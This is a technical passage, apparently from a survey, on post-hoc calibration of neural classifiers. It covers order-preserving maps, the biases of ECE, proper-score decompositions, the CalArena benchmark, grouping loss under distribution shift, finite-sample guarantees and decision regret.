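Vector scaling, matrix scaling and shifts can all change the predicted class, as in the $\ln 2$ example. If the calibration set is small, some of these changes will be mistakes. *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues, 2020) proposed maps that always rank the classes in the same order as the network, including any ties, so the top $k$ labels stay the same for every $k$.

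Their method sorts the logits from highest to lowest, multiplies each gap between neighbours by a positive factor, rebuilds the logits from the new gaps and returns the classes to their original positions. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 have gaps of 3 and 1. Halving the first gap and keeping the second gives logits of 2.5, 1 and 0, which lowers the top probability from 0.94 to 0.77. A small neural network computes the factors from the logits, so the factors can differ between inputs. If all the factors are the same constant, the map is temperature scaling.

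Rahimi and colleagues also describe two narrower families with less room to overfit. An order-invariant map treats all classes alike, so swapping two logits swaps the corresponding outputs. A diagonal map computes each new logit only from the old logit of the same class. They prove that a continuous diagonal map preserves the order of the logits only if it applies the same increasing function to every class.

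Under that theorem, vector scaling can only apply a single temperature, which agrees with the result on linear maps in the previous section. The shift-only map would have no effect, because giving two classes different shifts would reverse their order on some input where their logits are nearly equal.

The $\ln 2$ example shows what the restriction can cost. Suppose that among inputs with an output of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the true frequencies are the shifted values, about 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15. An order-preserving map must keep class 1 above class 2, so the best it can do is bring both close to 0.42:

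| | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 1.070 | 38% |
| Best order-preserving correction | 1.016 | 38% |
| Shift of $\ln 2$ | 1.012 | 46% |

The order-preserving map gets nearly all of the possible reduction in log loss, but it still predicts the less common class. The restriction is therefore a bigger drawback for someone who needs better labels than for someone who only needs better probabilities.

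In Rahimi and colleagues' experiments, penalized matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration never changed accuracy by more than about one percentage point, while an unconstrained neural network used as a calibration map lowered it by up to 33 points. Diagonal order-preserving maps had the lowest average error on five of six measures. Dirichlet calibration did best on the sixth, class-wise ECE, which would be expected if some of the remaining errors were specific to particular classes.

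## Measuring whether a calibration map helped

The ranking of calibration maps depends partly on the measure used, as the experiments with order-preserving maps showed. ECE, the most common measure, has defects that matter a good deal in such comparisons. Proper scores such as log loss avoid most of these defects.

### How the bins affect ECE

ECE compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, so errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose the bin from 0.8 to 1.0 holds 500 predictions with a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.95, and 500 with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the gap is zero, although every confidence is wrong by 0.10. Splitting the bin at 0.9 raises the ECE from 0 to 0.10.

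Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, a binned estimate never exceeds the true calibration error, because the absolute value of an average gap is at most the average absolute gap. They also show that for any fixed set of bins, there are data on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

They found a milder version of this in practice when they applied Platt scaling to the top-class confidence of an ImageNet network and measured the remaining error on 25,000 images. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, the error appeared to be about 0.02. With more bins, it was at least twice as high.

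Even without bins, ECE can change sharply when the predictions change only slightly, a weakness that Gopalan and Hu stress. A forecast of 0.5 for every input is calibrated if half the inputs are positive. If we change it to 0.501 for the positives and 0.499 for the negatives, each value occurs in only one class, and the exact ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. Binned ECE would also be 0.499 with two bins that meet at 0.5, but it would stay at 0 with a single bin from 0.4 to 0.6.

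### Bias in small samples

Adding bins does not solve the problem, because each bin then holds fewer examples. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated and a bin contains $m$ test examples with confidence $p$. The observed accuracy differs from $p$ by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. ECE takes the absolute value of the difference, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. The average absolute gap is about 0.8 standard deviations when the gap is roughly Gaussian.

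If all confidences are close to 0.8 and every bin has the same number of examples, this perfectly calibrated classifier has the following ECE on average:

| Test examples | 10 bins | 50 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 2,000 | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| 20,000 | 0.007 | 0.016 |

Measuring calibration error with too many bins can show errors that do not exist, while real errors can be hidden if there are too few. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes sorting the examples by predicted probability and comparing each with its neighbours, to avoid choosing a number of bins. The method sorts by a single probability per input, so it does not extend directly to full calibration with many classes.

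Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias for realistic classifiers. They fitted smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image networks, then simulated test sets from those curves, so they knew the true calibration error and could check the estimates against it. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers, which makes it a particular problem when comparing good calibration maps, since those produce classifiers that are close to perfectly calibrated.

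Roelofs and colleagues found that estimates of calibration error were less biased when bins held equal numbers of examples than when they had equal widths. Image networks give most inputs a confidence near 1, so equal-width bins put most examples in the top bin and very few in the others. They also proposed increasing the number of equal-count bins while accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. Even this method needed more than 10,000 examples to reliably detect a calibration error of 2 per cent, and with fewer than 500 it could reliably detect only errors above 10 per cent.

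The bias in binned ECE can change which map appears best. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues used their fitted curves to determine whether histogram binning, isotonic regression or temperature scaling worked best. Choosing the map with ordinary binned ECE gave the same answer for only three networks, while choosing it with their version of ECE did so for seven.

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) found that rankings of calibration methods for one CIFAR-10 network changed with the number of bins, and that using bins with equal numbers of examples made the rankings more stable. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), however, rankings stayed the same from 20 to 50 bins, possibly because segmentation networks classify every pixel of an image, so their bins contain far more examples.

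ECE can also mislead when used to compare different networks, because the more accurate of two equally well-calibrated networks tends to have the lower ECE. Minderer and colleagues derived the bias for a squared version of ECE and showed that, above 50 per cent accuracy, it shrinks as accuracy rises. The chance gaps in the table shrink in the same way, and would be little more than half as large at 95 per cent accuracy as at 80 per cent.

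### Why binning maps score well on ECE

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull prove that computing ECE amounts to fitting a calibration map on the test data (*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, 2022). The fitted map shifts all the probabilities in a bin up or down by the same amount, chosen by least squares. ECE is the average size of these shifts.

Histogram binning makes almost the same correction on the calibration set, since it replaces the probabilities in each bin with the observed share of positives. ECE on the test set then mostly reflects random differences between the two data sets. ECE also has less small-sample bias when the map has few distinct outputs. A map that can produce only ten values fills at most ten of the 15 bins, so ECE adds up fewer chance gaps.

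Binning also reduces the true calibration error by averaging. In the example with confidences of 0.85 and 0.95, a map that gives all 1,000 images a confidence of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated. But it no longer separates the images the classifier gets right 95 per cent of the time from those it gets right 85 per cent of the time, and ECE does not measure this loss.

Cancellation within bins, by contrast, makes smooth maps look better than they are, because it hides errors only when a bin contains several different outputs. The benchmark results later in this section suggest that the effects in favour of binning are usually stronger.

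### Calibration error and refinement error

Proper scores count both the miscalibration and the lost information. To separate them, take all the inputs that receive the same output $f(X)$, and let $C_k = P(Y = k \mid f(X))$ be the true frequency of class $k$ among them. Their expected log loss is

$$-\sum_k C_k \log f_k = \sum_k C_k \log\frac{C_k}{f_k} \;-\; \sum_k C_k \log C_k.$$

The first term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true frequencies and the output, which is zero only if the two are equal. The second is the entropy of the true frequencies, the log loss that remains if the classifier reports those frequencies. Averaged over all outputs, the first term is the calibration error and the second is the refinement error.

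The Brier score splits in the same way. With two classes, let $f$ be the predicted probability of a positive, $C$ the true frequency and $Y$ the label, 1 or 0. Writing $f - Y$ as $(f - C) + (C - Y)$ and squaring gives a cross term that averages to zero, because $Y$ has mean $C$ among these inputs. The rest is

$$E\bigl[(f - Y)^2 \mid f\bigr] = (f - C)^2 + C(1 - C).$$

For the 1,000 images with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.78, the log loss of 0.589 is the sum of a calibration error of 0.062 and a refinement error of 0.527. The Brier score of 0.186 is the sum of a calibration error of 0.014 and a refinement error of 0.172. Most of the loss in both cases is refinement error, which remains after the calibration is fixed. Every proper score can be split this way, and Berta and colleagues, in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, credit the general form of the split to a 2009 paper by Jochen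 Bröcker.

Refinement error has two sources. One is randomness in the outcome that remains even when everything about the input is known, which no classifier can remove. The other is that the network gives the same output to inputs with different chances of belonging to a class. A better network could distinguish these inputs, but a calibration map cannot because it maps identical outputs to the same value.

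A calibration map can keep two groups of inputs with different outputs separate or merge them by giving both the same new output, but it cannot split a group. Merging cannot lower refinement error. For example, if 90 per cent of inputs are positive in one group and 50 per cent in another of equal size, their Brier refinement errors are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which average 0.17. After merging, 70 per cent of inputs are positive and the refinement error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

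The same holds for every proper score, because the loss that remains after perfect calibration is a concave function of the class frequencies, so its value at an average is at least the average of its values. An invertible map, such as temperature scaling, merges no groups and leaves their class frequencies unchanged, so the refinement error stays the same. Merging groups with identical class frequencies doesn't change the refinement error either, which is why the ideal quadratic map could give two different scores the same probability without increasing that error.

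Refinement error is the lowest expected loss that any map on the outputs can reach. A map that replaces each output with the true frequencies $C$ reaches it. Calibration error is the classifier's current loss minus that minimum.

### Post-hoc improvement

In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues compare maps by their post-hoc improvement, the drop in a proper score $\ell$ that a map $g$ produces:

$$\Phi(g) = E\bigl[\ell(f(X), Y)\bigr] - E\bigl[\ell(g(f(X)), Y)\bigr].$$

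In practice, they replace both expectations with averages over the test set. By the split above, $\Phi(g)$ equals the calibration error the map removes minus the refinement error it adds. The added refinement error is never negative, so a positive $\Phi(g)$ means the calibration error has fallen by at least $\Phi(g)$. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, had already argued for measuring calibration improvements with proper scores, because the usual estimators of calibration error are biased.

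An example shows how this differs from ranking by ECE. A two-class classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 or 0.95, equally often, and the true frequencies are 0.10, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.90. With unlimited data and a separate bin for each output, four options compare as follows:

| Map | ECE | Calibration error (Brier) | Refinement error (Brier) | Brier score | Improvement |
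|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.006 | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0 |
| Temperature scaling, $T = 1.43$ | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.006 |
| Histogram binning, two bins | 0 | 0 | 0.174 | 0.174 | −0.009 |
| Overall frequency for every input | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.085 |

The last two maps remove all of the calibration error, so their ECE is perfect, but they make the predictions worse. Their improvement is negative because the information they lose outweighs the gain from better calibration. Temperature scaling leaves some miscalibration but still gives the best probabilities of the four.

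Ranking maps in this way does not require an estimate of calibration error. All the maps start from the same classifier, with the same original loss, so the map with the lowest test loss has the largest improvement. The test loss is an average over examples and requires neither bins nor an estimate of $C$. Kängsepp and colleagues prove a closely related result for two classes. At any given probability, if one map has a lower expected loss than another, it is closer to the true calibration map by the same amount, provided that distance is measured using the divergence that corresponds to the loss.

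### How much miscalibration remains

Post-hoc improvement does not measure how far the corrected probabilities still are from the true frequencies. An improvement of 0.006 could mean that the classifier began with a calibration error of 0.006 and now has none, or that it began with an error of 0.050 and the map had the wrong shape to remove most of it. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) express the remaining error exactly, as the expected divergence between the corrected probabilities and $C$. This equals the original calibration error minus the improvement, but its value is unknown because $C$ is unknown.

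One study tested how much of the squared calibration error is recovered by the drop in Brier score after recalibration, using data for which the true error was known. It took the outputs of 344 tabular classifiers, used a separate model to learn how often each class occurred at each output, and drew new labels with those frequencies. In the multiclass tasks, the drop after temperature scaling or structured matrix scaling typically recovered 4 to 14 per cent of the error. A more flexible map, which used boosted decision trees to refine temperature scaling, recovered 30 per cent. The true error may be easier to recover on real data, because the model that generated the labels can be less smooth than a real calibration map.

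The absolute error, which ECE also targets, is easier to estimate. With two classes, Berta and colleagues use a map only to decide whether a probability $f$ is too low or too high. On held-out examples, they average $Y - f$ where the map raises the probability and $f - Y$ where it lowers it. If the map always moves the probability in the right direction, the expected value is the average of $|C - f|$, even if the map moves it by the wrong amount. A wrong direction can only lower the expected value, so the estimate cannot be too high on average.

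In the two-class tests, this method recovered 84 per cent of the true absolute error in the median case. Random noise in the labels made its estimate too high in 13 to 34 per cent of trials, depending on the map. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same examples, as ECE does, were too high in 69 to 98 per cent of trials. Applying the method to the corrected probabilities estimates how much miscalibration remains after a correction, but the result is a lower bound, so it cannot show that the classifier is calibrated.

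### The CalArena benchmark

*CalArena* applies post-hoc improvement to 1,791 experiments. Each experiment pairs a data set with a trained model and includes the model's predictions on a validation set, for fitting the maps, and a test set, for comparing them.

About three quarters of the experiments use classical tabular models, such as logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and two simple neural networks. Another group uses recent tabular models, including foundation models such as TabPFN, which are pretrained on many tables. The vision experiments range from older convolutional networks such as ResNet to Vision Transformers and ConvNeXt.

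The main measure is improvement in Brier score, which Berta and colleagues prefer to log loss because a single zero probability can make log loss infinite. They summarise the results as win rates. A method's win rate in one experiment is the share of competitors it beats, counting the uncorrected model as a competitor. They then average this over all experiments in a benchmark, so a win rate of 0.95 means beating about 18 of 19 competitors on average.

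They compute 95 per cent intervals by repeatedly resampling the data sets, or the individual experiments where there are few data sets. The intervals for vision may be too narrow, because the 13 two-class experiments come from only three data sets and the results of several models trained on the same images are not independent.

Win rates ignore the size of an improvement, so it helps to look at both. The table gives the average drop in Brier score for a method with the highest, or nearly the highest, win rate on each benchmark:

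| Benchmark | Experiments | Leading method | Drop in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular, two classes | 832 | Quadratic scaling | 0.004 ± 0.004 |
| Recent tabular, two classes | 314 | Quadratic scaling | 0.003 ± 0.005 |
| Vision, two classes | 13 | Platt scaling on logits | 0.034 ± 0.015 |
| Classical tabular, more classes | 520 | Structured matrix scaling | 0.006 ± 0.004 |
| Recent tabular, more classes | 84 | One-versus-rest splines | 0.000 ± 0.001 |
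| Vision, more classes | 20 | Structured matrix scaling | 0.052 ± 0.018 |
| ImageNet | 8 | Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.004 ± 0.002 |

Calibration maps helped vision models far more than tabular ones. On classical two-class tabular models, no method gave a consistent benefit. The best methods had win rates of around 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for no correction. Histogram binning and Platt scaling on probabilities had lower win rates than no correction. Many of these models were already well calibrated, so a map had little to correct and could easily add noise.

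### Results for two classes

Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on logits and beta calibration had the highest average win rates across the three two-class benchmarks. All three apply a sigmoid to a simple function of the log-probabilities. A spline method that penalizes roughness came fourth. On the recent tabular models, quadratic scaling, beta calibration and splines all had win rates above 0.7, while the uncorrected models were below 0.5. On vision data, Platt scaling on logits had the highest win rate, above 0.8, while the uncorrected models were below 0.2.

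The benchmark also shows how much the choice of measure matters. On the classical two-class tabular models, the rankings by ECE and by Brier score are nearly reversed for some of the 20 entries:

| Method | Rank by ECE | Rank by Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning, equal counts | 1 | 20 |
| Bayesian binning into quantiles | 2 | 15 |
| Platt scaling followed by binning | 3 | 19 |
| Histogram binning, equal widths | 4 | 16 |
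| Isotonic regression | 5 | 12 |
| Beta calibration | 12 | 4 |
| Quadratic scaling | 13 | 1 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 17 | 6 |

In the most extreme case, on ImageNet, one-versus-rest histogram binning with equal-count bins lowered top-class ECE by 0.028 on average but also lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points. With ten bins, the top bin for each class holds a tenth of all images. An average image is in the top bin of about 100 of the 1,000 classes, each of which gives it a probability of only about 0.01. The correct class no longer stands out, but ECE stays low because the low confidence matches the low accuracy.

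Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth maps outperform binning, citing the advantage of centred isotonic regression over the ordinary stepped version. That advantage is clear on the tabular data, but on both vision benchmarks ordinary isotonic regression reduced the Brier score slightly more on average. Smoothness also did not prevent extreme errors. Both versions improved the Brier score of the classical two-class models but worsened their log loss by about 0.16 on average. A user who cares about rare but confident mistakes would therefore rank both versions much lower than one who goes by the Brier score.

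### Results for more than two classes

Structured matrix scaling had the highest average win rate over the three main multiclass benchmarks, ahead of structured vector scaling and ordinary vector scaling. Its lead was clearest on vision data, where its win rate was close to 0.95, compared with below 0.2 for the uncorrected models. On classical tabular models, its win rate was almost 0.7. On recent tabular models, it was level with one-versus-rest splines and vector scaling, but the improvements there were too small to matter much.

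Plain matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration, which fit as many parameters with no penalty or a weaker one, had average win rates barely better than temperature scaling's. On vision data, their average changes in Brier score were worse than those win rates suggest. Temperature scaling lowered the score by 0.041 and Dirichlet calibration by only 0.001, while plain matrix scaling raised it by 0.101.

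One-versus-rest methods became less competitive as the number of classes grew. Splines usually beat structured matrix scaling on tabular data sets with three classes, but fell behind when the comparison also included data sets with four, five and six classes. One-versus-rest Platt scaling on logits came fifth overall and ran about a hundred times faster than splines, so it may be a sensible choice when speed matters.

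On ImageNet, fitting a full matrix was too slow. Ensemble temperature scaling, which averages the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and a uniform distribution, won almost every comparison by Brier score. Structured vector scaling and temperature scaling came next, and both reduced log loss more on average. Every one-versus-rest method except Platt scaling made the predictions worse.

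Berta and colleagues also tried three general-purpose boosted-tree classifiers as calibration maps. Specialised maps usually beat them, even though the trees had the advantage of using held-out data to decide when to stop training early. On the classical two-class models, one of these classifiers, CatBoost, did better with shallower trees and with a requirement that the corrected probability rise with the original one, and it did best with both changes.

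### Limits of the benchmark

All methods ran with fixed settings, although some were designed to be tuned. This probably disadvantages Dirichlet calibration in particular, because Kull and colleagues chose its penalties by cross-validation. The results also concern full calibration, and the ranking could differ for someone who needs only a reliable confidence for the top class.

The comparison omits several methods. Rahimi and colleagues' order-preserving maps were too slow to run on the whole benchmark, and Berta and colleagues found no public code for Arad and Rosset's isotonic methods. Berta and colleagues also designed quadratic scaling and both structured methods, which is a reason for some caution about those methods' lead. But the predictions and code are public, so other researchers can repeat the comparison or add competing maps.

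The vision benchmarks are small, and there are no language models. Only a few of these maps could be applied to a language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), because it chooses among so many classes. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence about tabular classifiers, weaker evidence about image classifiers, and none about which map would work best for text generation.

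## What a calibration map assumes and where it fails

Benchmarks such as CalArena fit and test each calibration map on data from the same source. In practice, the inputs may change after the map is fitted. Even if they don't, a map that passes such a test can give many individual inputs the wrong probability.

### New inputs that differ from the calibration set

A calibration map assumes that the relationship between outputs and accuracy on the calibration set will still hold on new data. If only the class frequencies change and the new frequencies are known, a logit shift can update the probabilities. For most other changes, such as a new camera or worse weather, finding the right correction requires new labels.

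Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of this problem in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, fitted temperatures on undistorted validation images, and then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. With temperature scaling, ECE was low on mildly distorted images and rose significantly as the distortion increased, but it was still much lower than without correction. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks worked better on strongly distorted images, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

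Those networks were overconfident, and distortion made them more so. Newer networks can fail differently because many are underconfident on ordinary images. Hekler and colleagues tested six networks on 97 altered versions of ImageNet, 95 of them with artificial corruptions. As the corruption became more severe, the newer networks' uncorrected ECE fell because accuracy dropped faster than confidence, partly removing the original underconfidence. A temperature fitted on clean images still raised their confidence. For EVA, one of the newer networks, this increased ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five severity levels and by 0.034 at the fifth.

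For example, suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.80 on clean images and is right 88 per cent of the time. A temperature of 0.70 corrects this underconfidence. On corrupted images, the network's confidence is 0.65 and it is right 65 per cent of the time. It needs no correction there, but the same temperature raises its confidence to 0.71.

A correction can also make almost no difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers pretrained on satellite data. At a medium level of added cloud, a temperature fitted on clear images changed their ECE from 0.400 to 0.403.

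One remedy is to change the data used to fit the map. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated on shifted data than those trained from scratch. Temperature scaling improved their calibration significantly more when the fitting data included images from outside the task's classes. Adding these images makes the map more robust, but it doesn't measure how accurate the network will be on a particular new kind of image.

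### Different inputs with the same output

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.7 to two equally large groups of patients. In one group, 50 per cent have the disease, and in the other, 90 per cent do. Across both groups, 70 per cent have it, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its probability is 0.2 too high for the first group and 0.2 too low for the second. A calibration map cannot correct these errors because its only input is the classifier's output, which is the same for both groups.

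The size of this error is called the grouping loss. Let $Q$ be the true probability of a positive given everything about the input, and let $C$ be the average of $Q$ over all inputs with the same output $f$. With two classes, the Brier score splits into three parts:

$$E\bigl[(f-Y)^2\bigr] = \underbrace{E\bigl[(f-C)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{E\bigl[(C-Q)^2\bigr]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{E\bigl[Q(1-Q)\bigr]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

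For the two groups of patients, these parts are 0, 0.04 and 0.17. The last two add up to the refinement error.

An accurate classifier can still have a large grouping loss. Torabian and Urner (2024) prove in *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability* that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated and as accurate as possible without giving the true probabilities. For example, if the true rates in the two groups were 0.6 and 0.8, predicting the disease for everyone would be the best choice of label, but a predicted probability of 0.7 would be wrong for everyone. Torabian and Urner also point out that a user who doesn't know which other inputs received 0.7 learns little from it about the case at hand.

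Measuring the grouping loss is hard because $Q$ is unknown. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, estimate a lower bound. They sort inputs into confidence bins and use a decision tree to divide each bin into regions, based on the features in the network's second-to-last layer. They then compare the regions' accuracies on images not used to fit the tree. If a bin with an accuracy of 0.7 splits into equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss is at least 0.01. They subtract the differences expected from chance and from the range of confidences within each bin. The method does not detect variation inside a region.

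They applied this to networks trained on ImageNet, using both ordinary photographs and ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object. Half of the images in each collection served to fit an isotonic regression:

| Network and images | Calibration loss, before and after | Grouping loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ordinary photographs | 0.028, 0.000 | 0.002, 0.002 |
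| ConvNeXt Tiny, renditions | 0.017, 0.000 | 0.036, 0.039 |
| Vision Transformer B-16, renditions | 0.044, 0.000 | 0.019, 0.021 |

On renditions, isotonic regression removed the calibration loss but left the grouping loss almost unchanged. New labels from the changed distribution can therefore correct the average at each confidence, but the network remains overconfident on some kinds of rendition and underconfident on others. Before correction, the two losses on renditions add up to 0.053 for ConvNeXt and 0.063 for the Vision Transformer. After correction, the totals are 0.039 and 0.021, so the Vision Transformer becomes the better choice, if the lower bounds are a fair guide.

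Perez-Lebel and colleagues got a similar result with BART, a language model they used to decide whether a question belonged to a given topic. They found no grouping loss on the five topics it was trained on and a loss of 0.015 on five new ones, both before and after recalibration.

### Miscalibration that the map cannot express

Each map also assumes something about the shape of the error. Platt scaling, for example, could calibrate two groups of inputs that a single temperature could not. A more flexible map solves this problem if the groups have different outputs, but when the outputs are the same, the correction must also depend on the input.

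Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such groups in language models without specifying the groups in advance. They define a miscalibration field, $\delta(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid x) - f(x)$, which is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident. In a simulation with three clusters of inputs, the true logits equalled the model's logits in the first cluster, were 1 higher in the second and were 1 lower in the third, so an output of 0.7 corresponded to true probabilities of 0.70, 0.86 and 0.46. The field was nonzero in two of the clusters, but the overall reliability diagram looked almost perfect because the errors cancelled.

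The method estimates the field by training a small network on the language model's internal representation of each input. The network learns to place inputs with similar errors close together, and the average of $Y - f(x)$ over an input's neighbours estimates $\delta(x)$. A penalty prevents the network from isolating single examples, whose errors are mostly noise. In the simulation, the estimate had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field.

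They then studied 12 language models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters that had not been trained as assistants, using four benchmarks. Three consisted of multiple-choice questions, and in the fourth, the model had to pick which of two responses a person had preferred. For each of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, they compared the calibration error on all test examples with the error in the worse of two regions, one that the field marked as overconfident and one as underconfident. In 18 combinations, the error in the worse region was at least 0.06 higher. These regions contained 41 per cent of the test examples on average.

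A search for bad regions can find some by chance. To test for this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the training and validation labels for six combinations and repeated the whole search 20 times. The difference in error was always larger with the real labels, but it was not always zero with the shuffled ones. For Qwen3-8B on the preference task, it was 0.135 with real labels and 0.063 with shuffled labels. The measured differences therefore probably overstate the effect in some cases. The estimated fields were similar across random training seeds, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.98.

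Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration over the data as a whole, but their effects within the regions were inconsistent, and they often made calibration worse on inputs that had been well calibrated. A local correction based on the field reduced the error in both the overconfident and underconfident regions without worsening calibration elsewhere. The comparison favours the local correction because the same field defines the regions and supplies the correction. Still, it shows that the model's internal representation contains information about the model's reliability that its confidence alone does not capture.

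### A calibration set that is too small

Even a map of the right form can be wrong if there are too few examples to fit it. A finite-sample guarantee limits this error without assuming anything about the shape of the miscalibration. Viti and Holler (2026), in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, use a definition of this kind. A method is $(\varepsilon, \alpha)$-conditionally calibrated if, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, every output $r$ of the corrected classifier $h$ satisfies

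$$\bigl|P(Y = 1 \mid h(X) = r) - r\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

This must hold for any network and any data distribution. Temperature scaling cannot meet the definition for small $\varepsilon$, because even with unlimited data the best temperature can leave large errors. Histogram binning can meet it, a result Viti and Holler credit to Gupta and Ramdas.

The argument is short if the bins are fixed in advance and each contains $m$ independent calibration examples. Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed share of positives in a bin differs from the true share by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that this happens in any of $B$ bins is at most $B$ times as large. Setting that total equal to $\alpha$ gives

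$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2B/\alpha)}{2m}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the guaranteed limits on the error are:

| Calibration examples | 10 bins | 50 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 0.016 | 0.042 |

A limit of 0.01 with ten bins would require about 265,000 labelled examples. The typical error is much smaller than the limit, because the limit has to cover the worst bin and the least favourable distribution. Using fewer bins gives a stronger guarantee but loses information, because more inputs are merged. The guarantee also covers only averages over inputs with the same output, so it would hold for the classifier that gives 0.7 to both groups of patients.

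Calibration also assumes that examples are independent, but pixels in image segmentation are not. Neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label, so 50 images with 100,000 pixels each provide far less evidence than five million independent examples. Viti and Holler derive a limit that allows for this dependence, but they estimate the strength of the dependence with another fitted model, so the guarantee is only approximate. On nine data sets, binning was the only method that could keep the error of every output below 0.1 with a probability above 90 per cent. Their measure does not count the information that binning loses.

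### What recalibration is worth in a decision

Whether these errors matter depends on the decision. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) study choices between two actions. They measure regret, the expected utility lost compared with deciding from the true probabilities, and divide it into a part that recalibration can remove and a part due to the grouping loss.

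In the image-checking example from the first section (1 unit for a check, 5 for an uncaught error), the threshold for skipping a check is $t = 0.8$, the network's confidence was 0.9 and the true accuracy was $c = 0.78$. The calibration regret per image is

$$R_{\text{cal}} = U\,|c - t|$$

if the original and corrected probabilities are on opposite sides of $t$, and zero otherwise. Here $U$ is the sum of the extra costs of the two possible mistakes. Skipping a needed check costs 4 more than checking, and an unneeded check costs 1 more than skipping, so $U = 5$. The regret is therefore 0.1 per image, or 100 units for 1,000 images, as in the first section. If accuracy had been 0.82, the regret would have been zero despite the miscalibration, because skipping the checks would have been the right decision anyway.

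Now suppose the classifier's accuracy is 0.60 on 500 of the 1,000 images and 0.96 on the other 500. The corrected probability is 0.78 for all of them, so the user checks every image at a cost of 1,000 units. Someone who could tell the two groups apart would check only the first group, for 500 units, and accept 20 errors in the second, for 100 units. The grouping regret is 400 units, four times what recalibration saved.

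The grouping loss alone does not determine this regret, because it also matters which side of the threshold the true probabilities fall on. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove limits that hold for any distribution. If $G$ is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs with the same output, the grouping regret $R_{\text{group}}$ satisfies

$$U\,\max(G - V,\, 0) \;\le\; R_{\text{group}} \;\le\; \frac{U}{2}\Bigl(\sqrt{G + (c-t)^2} - |c-t|\Bigr),$$

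where $V = c(t - c)$ if $c$ is below $t$ and $(1-c)(c-t)$ otherwise. In the example, $G = 0.0324$ and $V = 0.0156$, so the limits are 84 and 403 units for the 1,000 images. The actual regret of 400 is close to the upper one. For a given $G$, both limits are highest when $c = t$, so grouping loss does the most harm when the corrected probability is close to the decision threshold.

They tested the theory on hate-speech detection, with six pretrained language models, 14 data sets and 11 decision thresholds. Their estimate of the calibration regret predicted the benefit of isotonic regression well ($r^2 = 0.88$), while ECE hardly predicted it. ECE counts every gap between confidence and accuracy, including those that do not change a decision. Isotonic regression improved decisions more than four other recalibration methods did, including Platt scaling and histogram binning.

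Larger gains required methods that also use the text. Retraining the model's last layer helped more than recalibration, and so did training a new classifier on the text features together with the original probabilities. But the new classifier could take ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression when it used boosted trees. A faster method recalibrates separately within regions of the feature space, but its gains were smaller. Estimating the grouping regret first can show whether the extra work is likely to be worthwhile, although the estimate predicted the gains beyond recalibration less well ($r^2$ of about 0.5).

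### The evidence behind a probability

A corrected probability also does not indicate how much data supports it. Suppose one bin contains 20 calibration examples, 14 of them positive, and another contains 20,000, 14,000 of them positive. Histogram binning returns 0.7 for both, although the standard error is 0.10 in the small bin and 0.003 in the large one.

The number of examples in a bin can affect a decision even when the grouping loss is zero. Suppose someone should act only if the true probability is above 0.6. In the large bin, it almost certainly is. In the small bin, a true probability of exactly 0.6 would produce at least 14 positives out of 20 about a quarter of the time, so the evidence for acting is weak. Both users see the same 0.7, even though the small bin's estimate has more epistemic uncertainty, which more examples could reduce.

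## Decalibration: shifting logits within a likelihood budget

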